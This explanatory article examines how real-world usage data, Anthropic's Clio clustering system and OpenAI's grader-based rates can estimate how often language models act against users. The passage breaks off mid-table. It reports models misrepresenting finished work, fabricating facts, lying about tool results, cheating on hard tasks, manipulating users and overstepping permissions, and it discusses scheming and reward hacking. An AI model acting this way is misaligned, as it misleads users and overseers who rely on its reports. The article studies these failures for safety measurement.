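# Real-world usage evidence on how often language models act against their users

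## What counts as a model acting against its user

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies to what people type. Companies release these models as chat assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and increasingly as agents, which use tools to do things like edit files, run commands and fill in web forms. Researchers call a model aligned when it does what its developers and users intend, and misaligned when it doesn't.

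Much of the evidence about alignment comes from tests in which researchers build a situation and watch how a model responds. Ordinary use provides another kind of evidence, found in conversation logs, thumbs-down ratings, complaints and news stories. Researchers can use these records to try to estimate how often models deceive, harm, threaten or disobey their users, and to judge whether the models have anything like an agenda of their own.

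### The inference from everyday use

An optimistic reading of the record runs as follows:

1. People use language models on a vast scale.
2. If the models had a disposition to act against their users, use on that scale would produce many visible failures.
3. Observers see few serious failures.
4. So the models probably lack the disposition.

The argument is probabilistic, and its strength depends mostly on premise 2. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has the disposition, and a 90 per cent chance that the disposition, if present, would have shown up by now. A clean record should then lower their estimate to about 2 per cent. But suppose the disposition appears only in rare circumstances, or the model conceals it, and the chance that it would have shown up is only 30 per cent. The same record should then lower the estimate only to about 15 per cent.

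Few people rely on this argument alone. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, takes an optimistic view in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, arguing that alignment increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one model tries to draw another into misbehaving, for instance by telling it that it faces imminent shutdown, and a separate model judges the transcript. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved a good deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Leike uses everyday experience only as supporting evidence, remarking that anecdotes and user impressions fit the audit results. He also warns that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce.

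Others have moved in the same direction for a mixture of reasons. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, and that he finds current models more aligned than he had expected. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes the absence of very significant scheming (a model working covertly against its overseers) as perhaps the best news in the field so far. It also acknowledges a difficulty that bears directly on premise 2, which is that today's models already know a lot about their own situation, so if they did become schemers, researchers would find it hard even to measure their alignment. A favourable view of current models need not extend to later ones. Evan Hubinger, a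 colleague of Leike's, calls most current models pretty well aligned in his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025).

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models oversold their results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without making it clear that they had. He would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest. His use is unusual because he often runs agents for long stretches on tasks that are hard to check, and he expects ordinary programming under close supervision to go better. He suspects the behaviour is a jumble of habits that training rewarded because graders could not tell good work from work that only looked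 good. He does not infer coherent malign goals or intentional sabotage.

An AI company employee, whom other participants call Sam, comes closest to the bare inference in a comment on Greenblatt's essay. Sam accepts the faults that Greenblatt describes but lists others that seemed plausible a few years ago for models this capable and that Sam thinks have not appeared. According to Sam, current models do not pursue malign goals across many contexts, scheme, strategically cover up their mistakes, or try to steer the world beyond the task in front of them. Sam argues that people who treat each new failure as bad news should treat these absences as good news. Sam adds that people who respond that models may be misaligned in these ways without anyone being able to tell should be trying very hard to produce evidence of it.

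Greenblatt agreed with most of the list. He was less sure about cover-ups, which might happen at some very low rate without anyone knowing. He disagreed with Sam about how much the absences should change anyone's mind. As best he could reconstruct his views of 2024, he would have given only about a 2 per cent chance that models at today's level would be schemers, so the absences could not lower his estimate by much. Two people can therefore agree on nearly every fact about how models now behave and still be reassured to different degrees, depending on what they expected beforehand.

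### Six things that get counted together

The phrase "serious failures" in Premise 3 is misleading when used loosely, because complaints about models mix at least six kinds of behaviour.

Honest error is the most familiar way a model leaves its user worse off. For example, a user asks when a treaty came into force and the model gives the wrong year. A similar mistake about a drug dose could do serious harm. Such mistakes are evidence about the model's reliability, but not about whether it is acting against its user.

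Then there is harmful help that the user requested. Someone asks for a cruel message to send to a colleague, and the model writes it. Two OpenAI researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, put most such cases on a list of their own. It holds eleven categories of disallowed content, meaning output that the developer's rules forbid, such as hate, extremism and advice on violent wrongdoing. A separate list holds eight categories of misalignment, among them fabricated facts, lying about tools and misrepresenting whether work is complete. A model that writes the cruel message has disobeyed its developer and obeyed its user. If this shows any disposition at all, it is too much compliance. (The line is not perfectly clean, since self-harm and emotional reliance also stand on the disallowed list, and there the person at risk is usually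 the user.)

A model can also harm users by agreeing with them. Anthropic gives the example of a user in a difficult relationship who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. The model confirms the suspicion without question, and perhaps drafts a confrontational message that the user sends and later regrets. But the model has followed the user's lead, and Anthropic's researchers found that people in such conversations usually seek out these answers and accept them with little resistance. This agreement is a failure of care, but it is weak evidence that the model has a purpose opposed to the user's.

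When a model deceives a user about its own work, the user hasn't asked for the deception and would object on finding out. Greenblatt had a model set up some new development machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported the task as done. When he later found the machines misconfigured and asked about it, the model's answer showed that it had detected the failure before reporting success. A participant in the discussion of the essay quoted a similar story from Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who asked Claude for a plot with a standard uncertainty band. Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because it looked too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

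Hostile or manipulative replies, such as an insult or a threat after a user points out a mistake, are rarer in these accounts and easier to recognise. At first sight, such a reply is evidence against the inference, but one has to check whether the user had first asked the model to play a villain.

People most fear a model pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Sam's example is a model that tries to funnel money to causes it favours by slipping influence into unrelated conversations. A related behaviour, which Anthropic calls overeagerness, looks similar from outside. An agent uses a password-like key that it had no permission to use, or deletes files, to finish the job it was given. That agent has broken its limits, sometimes dangerously, but it is still pursuing the user's goal.

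Which of these behaviors count against the inference depends on what the conclusion means, and people shift between two versions of it. The modest version is that models do not mistreat the people they work for. Deception about finished work refutes this version wherever it is common, whatever its cause, and so do unprovoked threats. The ambitious version is that models have no agenda of their own. Greenblatt's examples do not refute this version, as he acknowledges, because a model can habitually make work look finished without having any further aim. Only a goal that nobody assigned, or deception and manipulation in service of such a goal, would be strong evidence against it. Honest errors and requested harm have little bearing on either version, however many a company counts.

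Honest errors are harder to distinguish from deception in practice than in theory. An invented quotation may be an honest error if the model could not distinguish it from a real one, or deception if its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) shows that it had failed to find a source. The user sees the same words in both cases. Sheahan and Carroll note that judging whether a model misrepresented its uncertainty can be easier with the chain of thought in view, but outsiders generally do not have access to it.

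### Turns, conversations and users

Even after the behaviour is defined, how often it occurs depends on whether we count turns, conversations or users. A turn is one reply by the assistant, and a conversation is a whole chat, which may contain one turn or hundreds. A user may have many conversations. Prevalence is the share of turns, conversations or users in which the behaviour occurs, and these three shares can differ widely.

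Suppose a service has 100 users. In a month, each user has 10 conversations, and the assistant replies 5 times in each, which makes 1,000 conversations and 5,000 assistant turns. The model falsely claims to have finished a task in 20 of those turns, which are spread across 8 conversations with 4 users.

| Unit | Affected | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 20 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| Conversations | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
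| Users | 4 | 100 | 4% |

All three percentages are correct, and the largest is ten times the smallest. If the same 20 false claims had fallen on 20 different people, one each, the rate per turn would still be 0.4 per cent, but the rate per conversation would rise to 2 per cent and the rate per user to 20 per cent. One reader made a similar point in reply to Greenblatt, arguing that a person who keeps repeating a deception is dishonest, but that a manager who sees a hundred junior staff each make the same mistake once would not call young people pathological. A model holds millions of separate conversations, so it is not obvious which comparison fits.

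Published figures use different units, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Sheahan and Carroll had models write a new final turn for each stored conversation and graded that turn, so their count of new failures would exclude a fault earlier in the chat. Anthropic, studying conversations that might weaken a user's judgment, rated each conversation as a whole. OpenAI's usage data, published in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), show people using ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Having more conversations in a month gives a user more chances to meet a failure, so the monthly rate per user can rise while the rate per conversation stays flat.

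Measuring the rate over all conversations can also hide a problem that is common in a few of them. On some kinds of very hard task, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. Suppose such tasks make up one in 10,000 conversations. If the model cheats in half of those, it cheats in 0.005 per cent of all conversations. That figure would look reassuring in a company report but would not help anyone who uses the model for such tasks.

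Nobody disputes premise 1. OpenAI said at a press briefing on 2 December 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, over 100 million of them paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That figure does not measure how many conversations they hold. Earlier in the year, OpenAI said that its programming interface, which other companies use to build on its models, was processing more than 15 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute, or over 21 trillion a day.

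Usage on this scale gives any disposition to act against users many chances to appear, as premise 2 requires, but it also means that even very rare behaviour will produce a steady supply of cases. If each weekly ChatGPT user had just one conversation a week, a failure in one out of every 10,000 conversations would still occur 120,000 times a week. A few dozen alarming screenshots are therefore compatible with almost any underlying rate. So is a lack of news reports, since only the user would ever see most of those 120,000 conversations.

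Counting bad turns is starting to work less well as a measure, because some agents now do much of their work between replies, which such a count leaves out. At the same December briefing, OpenAI said its personal agents, called dots, were now available on its $20-a-month plan. According to Mediasat, a dot is always on and acts without a prompt, watching connected email and calendars and browsing websites on its own computer.

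## How companies analyse conversations without reading them

Companies already have logs of how their models treat users, but users send millions of messages a day, too many for staff to read, and a lot of them are private. Several companies therefore rely on privacy-preserving analysis, in which a language model labels and groups conversations and staff see only aggregate results. The best documented system is Anthropic's Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which the company now calls Anthropic Insights.

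Anthropic built Clio to discover what kinds of conversation take place, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. Measuring how often a model misleads people instead requires a grader, which is a language model prompted to label whether a conversation or turn shows a defined behaviour. Both approaches make mistakes, and when a behaviour is rare, the mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases.

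### From conversations to clusters

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the system in enough detail for others to build their own. For an overview of how people use Claude, they began with a random sample of a million conversations from eight days in October 2024, with each conversation equally likely to be selected. The sample covered users on the free and Pro plans and excluded business customers. For some other analyses, they sampled Claude's replies and then kept one entry per conversation. This favours long chats, because a chat with fifty replies has about fifty times as many chances of selection as a chat with one. If a model tends to go wrong late in long chats, sampling by reply will show a higher failure rate than sampling by conversation.

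Clio next extracts attributes, which Anthropic calls facets, from each conversation. A simple program can count the turns, but for most other facets a small, cheap model reads the transcript and answers a fixed question, such as what the user wanted overall. It is instructed to answer in at most two sentences, leave out names and other identifying details, and assume neither good nor bad faith. In one example that Tamkin and colleagues give from WildChat, a public dataset of a million chats, a user wanted a caption for a video about why small local businesses should use video marketing. The model summarised this as a request for a social media caption about the benefits of digital marketing.

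Another program converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into k groups. It starts with k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This aims to minimise the total squared distance between summaries and their centres. A large run can have many thousands of groups. Anthropic does not publish its values of k, because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity could pass without forming its own group.

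A larger model names the clusters. Clio gives it 50 random summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the name can reflect what is distinctive. The caption request ended up in a cluster called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". Thousands of such names are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the names and descriptions, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent, and renames each parent to fit the clusters assigned to it. Clio repeats the process until the top level has few enough categories to browse. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

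Privacy checks run at four points:

1. The model that summarises conversations has instructions to omit private information.
2. Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that names clusters also has instructions to omit private information.
4. An auditing model scores each name and description from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes clusters that fail. A score of 3, the lowest acceptable, means that the details might narrow the field to a few thousand people.

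The minimum cluster size protects users, but it also removes some of the misbehaviour that researchers would most want to find. If a model threatened a dozen users in unrelated conversations, Clio would probably scatter those conversations among clusters about coding, homework and other topics. Even if they did form a cluster, it might be too small to keep. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential behaviour, and that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent. The lack of a threat cluster in Clio's results is therefore only weak evidence that threats are rare.

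### How far to trust the labels

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio against human judgment and against synthetic chats whose topics they already knew.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary match the conversation? | 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful | 96% accurate |
| Does each conversation belong in its cluster? | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | About 97% clearly belong |
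| Does Clio recover known topics? | 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages | 94%, against 5% for guessing |
| Does it recover known topics when requests are harmful? | 19,488 synthetic chats | 84% |
| Do its harm scores rank conversations as people do? | The same 200 real conversations | Rank correlation of 0.84 |

In a privacy test on 5,000 conversations, the auditing model found private information in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, about 1.5 per cent of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor is itself a version of Claude, but it classified 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples correctly.

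These are good results for a system that reports what people ask for, but they are much weaker evidence that Clio can tell when a model has behaved badly. Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), notes that the accuracy figures come from facets describing topics. The 2024 tests did not cover facets in which Claude judges a model's behaviour, so the figures don't show that such judgments are accurate. For example, an accurate summary of Ryan Greenblatt's request would say that he wanted help setting up some development machines. It would not mention that the model had reported success after seeing the setup fail.

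A researcher can add a facet with a question about what the model did wrong, but if the question doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault, however small, in every conversation. The prompts used to name clusters also slightly favour names that clearly describe harm. In Anthropic's examples, agreeing with a user can become "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer given without hedging can become "overconfidence". Cluster sizes are also unstable, because two runs on the same data produce different groupings. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic recommends using clusters to learn what kinds of problem occur, and measuring how common they are with classifiers that sort conversations into fixed categories.

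### What Anthropic has used it for

For safety work, Anthropic runs a version of Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final audit. According to its help page for users, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a small number of authorised staff can trace these results to individual accounts.

This version is good at finding abuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but the accounts were acting together, and Anthropic removed them. It also removed a network of accounts that used one elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and other accounts that resold access to Claude.

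Anthropic has also used Clio when it did not know what to expect. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Staff used the results to refine their safeguards and act against some accounts. Before that year's American elections, they ran Clio on conversations about politics and voting. Much of the use they found was harmless, such as explaining how the political system works. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

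Clio can also expose mistakes in other safety tools. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score a sample of 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the scores with the flags raised by Anthropic's existing classifiers. Clusters with higher scores tended to have more flags (a correlation of 0.71). Where the two measures disagreed, the researchers found likely classifier errors. These included false flags on requests for help with CVs, programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also included missed flags: the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31 per cent of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The model may still have refused requests that the classifiers missed. The comparison treats Claude's scores as correct, so it would not reveal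 errors that Claude and the classifiers shared.

Nearly all of this work concerns users misusing Claude, but *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used the same tools to study Claude's own behaviour. The study began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies called for interpretation rather than mainly facts. Claude then listed the values in those replies, counting any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence a reply. It identified 3,307 values, of which helpfulness and professionalism were the most common. Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8 per cent of the time.

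Claude resisted the user's values in 5.4 per cent of these conversations, strongly in 3.0 per cent and mildly in 2.4 per cent. The figure is about 8.4 per cent of the conversations that had user values to respond to, which were 64.3 per cent of the total. Strong resistance typically came when users wanted harmful or unethical material, such as hacking techniques. This is literally disobedience, but it does not suggest a hidden agenda, because Anthropic trains Claude to resist in such cases and Claude does so openly.

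A few rare values look more worrying. Labels such as "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation" each appeared in less than 0.16 per cent of the 308,210 conversations, and most appeared in about 0.01 per cent, or roughly 30 conversations. Huang and colleagues treated these as possible jailbreaks, meaning prompts that users write to get around a model's training, and passed them to Anthropic's safety teams. The explanation is plausible, since the labels tended to come up in particular kinds of task. But the label "dominance" fits both a conversation in which a user persuaded Claude to play a tyrant and one in which Claude became domineering without encouragement. Huang and colleagues note that their method does not record whether a value appeared first on the user's side or on Claude's, which we would need to know to decide whether a model has an agenda of its own.

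The researchers also warn that Claude may be predisposed to see helpfulness in its own replies. Their results are good evidence that Claude usually works toward what its users want, but weak evidence about rare exceptions, which the method either drops or cannot explain.

### Formal privacy guarantees and outside checks

Clio relies on a combination of imperfect filters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could still extract private medical details from synthetic chats in a local copy of Clio.

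The main alternative is differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what an analysis publishes. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record, such as a conversation. An analysis A is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) in S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, adding one conversation can raise the probability of any published result by no more than about 11 per cent. A reader could therefore learn very little about whether that conversation was in the data. Analysts usually meet the condition by adding random noise to their counts.

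Tamkin and colleagues found differential privacy hard to apply to Clio, because Clio produces free text instead of counts. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research, addresses this by grouping conversations with a differentially private clustering method, then picking keywords for each cluster from noisy counts of how many conversations contain them. A model describes each cluster from those keywords, without seeing the conversations. *SHIP* (2026), a later paper on differentially private analysis, says Urania can be regarded as a private version of Clio. Google's researchers have since used Urania to study how people generate and edit images. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), they stress that the privacy guarantee does not depend on a model removing every private detail, and report that evaluators preferred Urania's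 summaries to ones made without the privacy protection.

The guarantee makes rare failures harder to find. If one conversation can barely change the published results, the results cannot reliably reveal something that happened in only one conversation. Noise hardly affects a count of 50,000, but it can swamp a count of five. Clio loses rare cases because Anthropic chose a minimum cluster size, whereas in a differentially private system the loss follows from the guarantee itself, and a stronger guarantee hides more.

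Privacy also makes it hard for outsiders to check what companies report. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student, on the usage reports AI companies publish: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real conversations independently of the companies.

Anthropic has partly met the objection. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules, but it had no other say over the findings. It has published the aggregate data that the groups received. Before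 the groups received the data, Anthropic staff had altered or removed under 4 per cent of the clusters in each study.

The three outside groups chose the questions but could not check the answers, because Anthropic ran the analysis and they never saw the Claude conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the labels with the text, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford results because its staff strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted the clusters. Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The groups were studying collaboration, emotion and productivity, so the pilot did not provide an independent estimate of how often Claude deceives people.

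Researchers disagree about whether even this much access is safe. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's clusters and failed. Annamalai and colleagues think this audit assumed too weak an attacker, and argue that only formal guarantees will be enough. One of them, Peter Kairouz of Google, also worked on Urania. Requiring formal guarantees would make independent checks on rare failures even harder.

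### Correcting for grader error

Most published failure rates come from graders, including OpenAI's estimates of how often ChatGPT misleads people and the rates in Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. A grader's recall is the share of real cases that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real cases. When real cases are rare enough, a grader can have very low precision even if it wrongly flags only a tiny share of harmless conversations.

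Suppose that 10 conversations in 100,000 contain a real case of some behaviour. A grader with 90 per cent recall catches 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 99,990 conversations, that adds about 100 false flags. Only about 8 per cent of the roughly 109 flagged conversations are then real cases. A company that reported the flagged rate as the failure rate would overstate the problem about elevenfold.

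The same grader does much better on common behaviour:

| Real cases per 100,000 | Real cases flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

A researcher who knows how often the grader errs can correct for it. Let p be the true prevalence, r the recall, and f the share of harmless conversations that the grader wrongly flags. The flagged rate q is then

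q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, q is 0.109 per cent, so the corrected rate is (0.109 − 0.1) / (90 − 0.1) = 0.0001, or 10 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

The correction works badly when q and f are close, as they always are for very rare behaviour. If the grader flags 0.05 per cent of harmless conversations instead of 0.1 per cent, the same 109 flags imply about 66 real cases. If it flags 0.11 per cent, the formula gives a negative prevalence. People would have to check about 384,000 harmless conversations by hand to estimate f to within 0.01 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

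It is much easier to have people read the flagged conversations. If they find that 9 of the 109 are real, they know the precision directly, and can use

p = q × precision / r

But this requires someone to read users' conversations, which the research version of Clio was designed to avoid. A company can instead run a second grader on the flagged conversations. If the second grader confirmed 95 per cent of the real cases and only 5 per cent of the false ones, precision would rise from 8 to about 63 per cent. The gain would be smaller if the two graders tended to make the same mistakes, as two versions of the same model may well do.

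Recall is harder to check, because the one real case the grader missed is somewhere among the nearly 99,900 conversations it did not flag. Researchers can estimate recall from examples they write themselves, though real cases may be harder to spot. When a behaviour is common, missed cases outnumber false alarms, so the flagged rate is too low. For the grader in the example, this happens when prevalence is above about 1 per cent, and the flagged rate is too high when prevalence is below that.

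This gives optimists some reason to think that raw flagged rates exaggerate rare misconduct, provided that the grader can recognise the misconduct. But if a model misreports the contents of a document that is not in the transcript, the grader has nothing to check the claim against, and it may flag such conversations no more often than harmless ones. Then r equals f, the formula divides by zero, and the flagged rate would be the same whether the deception was rare or common.

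## How often ChatGPT misleads users or produces disallowed content

In June 2026, OpenAI published failure rates for 20 kinds of behaviour in ordinary ChatGPT use. The rates come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues mainly wanted to forecast how a new model would behave by replaying old conversations with it. To check their forecasts, they measured how released models behaved, and the results include rates for the kind of deception that Ryan Greenblatt described from his own work.

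### Which conversations OpenAI counted

The sample contains about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from two weeks of GPT-5.4. Software first removed names and other identifying details. GPT-5 Thinking then labelled only the last assistant turn in each conversation, using a separate prompt for each kind of behaviour. The results are therefore rates per turn, and the rate per conversation is probably higher.

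Williams and colleagues left out a lot of traffic:

- conversations of users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of a user's history
- conversations with file attachments, which the researchers' software could not process
- OpenAI's own employees
- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- products that other companies build on OpenAI's programming interface

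They also studied only the Thinking models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with GPT-5, a faster model answers most questions and the Thinking model handles the harder ones. So the sample probably misses most of what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI suspects that models without a chain of thought deceive people in similar ways, but finds their deception much harder to check for.

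It is hard to tell whether the exclusions raise or lower the rates. They remove nearly all long coding jobs and work on uploaded documents, where a false report of success could do the most damage. They also remove Temporary Chats, whose users may ask for more sensitive material. But the Thinking models get harder questions than the fast ones, which gives them more opportunities to bluff.

### Misaligned actions

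Eight of the 20 categories are misaligned actions, meaning actions the user did not ask for and would object to. The rates are per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Behaviour | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | The reply states something as true although the chain of thought indicates that it isn't | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work | The model claims to have done the task or answered the question, but has not | 256.0 | 259.1 |
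| Concealed uncertainty | The reply makes doubtful or partial information look certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | The model misreports what a tool returned, or makes up a result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | The model does sums with its browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claimed experiences | The model claims experiences, belongings or contacts in the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
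| Needless confirmation | The model asks an unnecessary question instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claimed background work | The model says it is still working on something when it is not | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The four most common categories add up to 1,035 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the number of turns affected may be lower because one turn can fall into several categories. For example, a turn in which the model invents a search result and then reports what it "found" could count as both lying about tools and fabricating facts. Based on the grader's labels, between 0.32 and 1.04 per cent of turns have at least one of the four faults. The lower figure assumes that the categories overlap as much as possible, so that every affected turn contains a fabricated fact, and the higher figure assumes that they never overlap.

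These rates are high enough to matter to a single user. Someone who gets 20 replies a day would get 600 in a month, of which two to six would contain at least one of the four faults, though the user would probably notice few of them.

Ordinary mistakes are much more common. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card, shows at least one major factual error in 4.8 per cent of responses from GPT-5 Thinking and 22.0 per cent from its predecessor, o3. The comparison is loose because the models and graders differ from those in the table, but users seem to encounter well over ten honest errors for every fabrication the grader can identify.

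The phrase "that the grader can identify" excludes some fabrications. For misaligned actions, the grader reads the model's chain of thought as well as its reply, and it counts a fabricated fact only if the reasoning shows that the model knowingly made it up. Otherwise, the fabrication looks like an honest error.

Graders can also flag honest replies by mistake. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives for fabricated facts. For example, a reply might no longer match the altered text around it, and the grader could mistake the mismatch for an invention. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but they do not give precision and recall for each category. Suppose the fabricated-facts grader catches 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest turns.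 Correcting for these errors would lower GPT-5.4's rate from 322 to about 247 per 100,000. Errors of that size would make the estimates for rare categories unreliable, though the estimates for the most common categories would still be usable.

A copying mistake also led the researchers to record GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000. They corrected it to 267.7 after they had looked at the results for GPT-5.4. Nobody outside OpenAI could have caught the mistake from the conversations themselves.

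### Disallowed content

Eleven more categories cover disallowed content. The rates are again per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Category | What it covers | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Sexual material that OpenAI forbids | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | Abuse, hostility or threats aimed at a person or group | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | Abusive or demeaning content about protected groups | 17.9 | 39.0 |
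| Emotional reliance | Encouraging harmful dependence on the model, or manipulating the user | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Violence | Forbidden graphic descriptions of injury | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content about minors | Forbidden sexual material involving children | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Helping with crime that involves no direct violence | 13.3 | 11.4 |
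| Mental health | Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | Propaganda, recruitment or help for extremist causes | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 3.7 |

For GPT-5.4, all 11 categories of disallowed content add up to about 312 per 100,000 turns, slightly less than fabricated facts alone. The rate at which ChatGPT breaks OpenAI's content rules is therefore quite different from the rate at which it misleads its users.

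Users probably asked for most of this content. The two wrongdoing categories are defined as complying with a request, so in those cases the model did what the user wanted. Williams and colleagues do not record whether users asked for the content in the other conversations, but it seems unlikely that ChatGPT often produces pornography for people who didn't request it. When GPT-5.5 scored badly on a test for hateful content, OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate text that was already hateful, which its rules allow.

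These failures can be serious, especially for the people the content targets, but in most of them the model is too compliant, as with the cruel message to a colleague.

Harassment is more ambiguous, because the category would include both an abusive letter to a neighbour that a user asked for and an unprovoked threat from ChatGPT to the user. Only the second is a model acting against its user. If the grader missed nothing, unprovoked threats and insults to users make up at most 63 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's turns, and probably far fewer.

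The user is usually the person at risk in the emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm categories, which together come to 41 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. Emotional reliance is the most relevant because its definition includes manipulation. Its rate more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Even in this category, the grader does not record whether the model encouraged the reliance or followed the user's lead.

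OpenAI's system cards also report scores on "challenging prompts", which OpenAI picks from real conversations because earlier models handled them badly. GPT-5.4 broke the harassment policy on 21 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.06 per cent of ordinary turns. The 21 per cent figure can help OpenAI compare models, but it is not a failure rate for daily use. OpenAI says that its later model GPT-6 Astra handles such requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison does not measure how often either model fails in ordinary conversations.

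### A hidden agenda or a finished-looking answer

Most of the misaligned actions in the first table make an answer look more complete or better supported than it is. A model that reports a search it never ran skips work and avoids reporting a failure, but this does not obviously advance any goal beyond the conversation.

The GPT-5 system card, much like Greenblatt, offers the plausible explanation that training rewarded answers that only looked good. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. A model that can fool the grader may therefore learn to sound sure even when its reasoning shows doubt.

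If this explanation is right, rewarding honesty about failure should reduce the deception, and OpenAI tried that. It gave GPT-5 Thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. It then compared the model with o3 on several tests:

| Test | o3 gave a deceptive response | GPT-5 Thinking gave a deceptive response |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about an image that researchers had removed | 87% | 9% |
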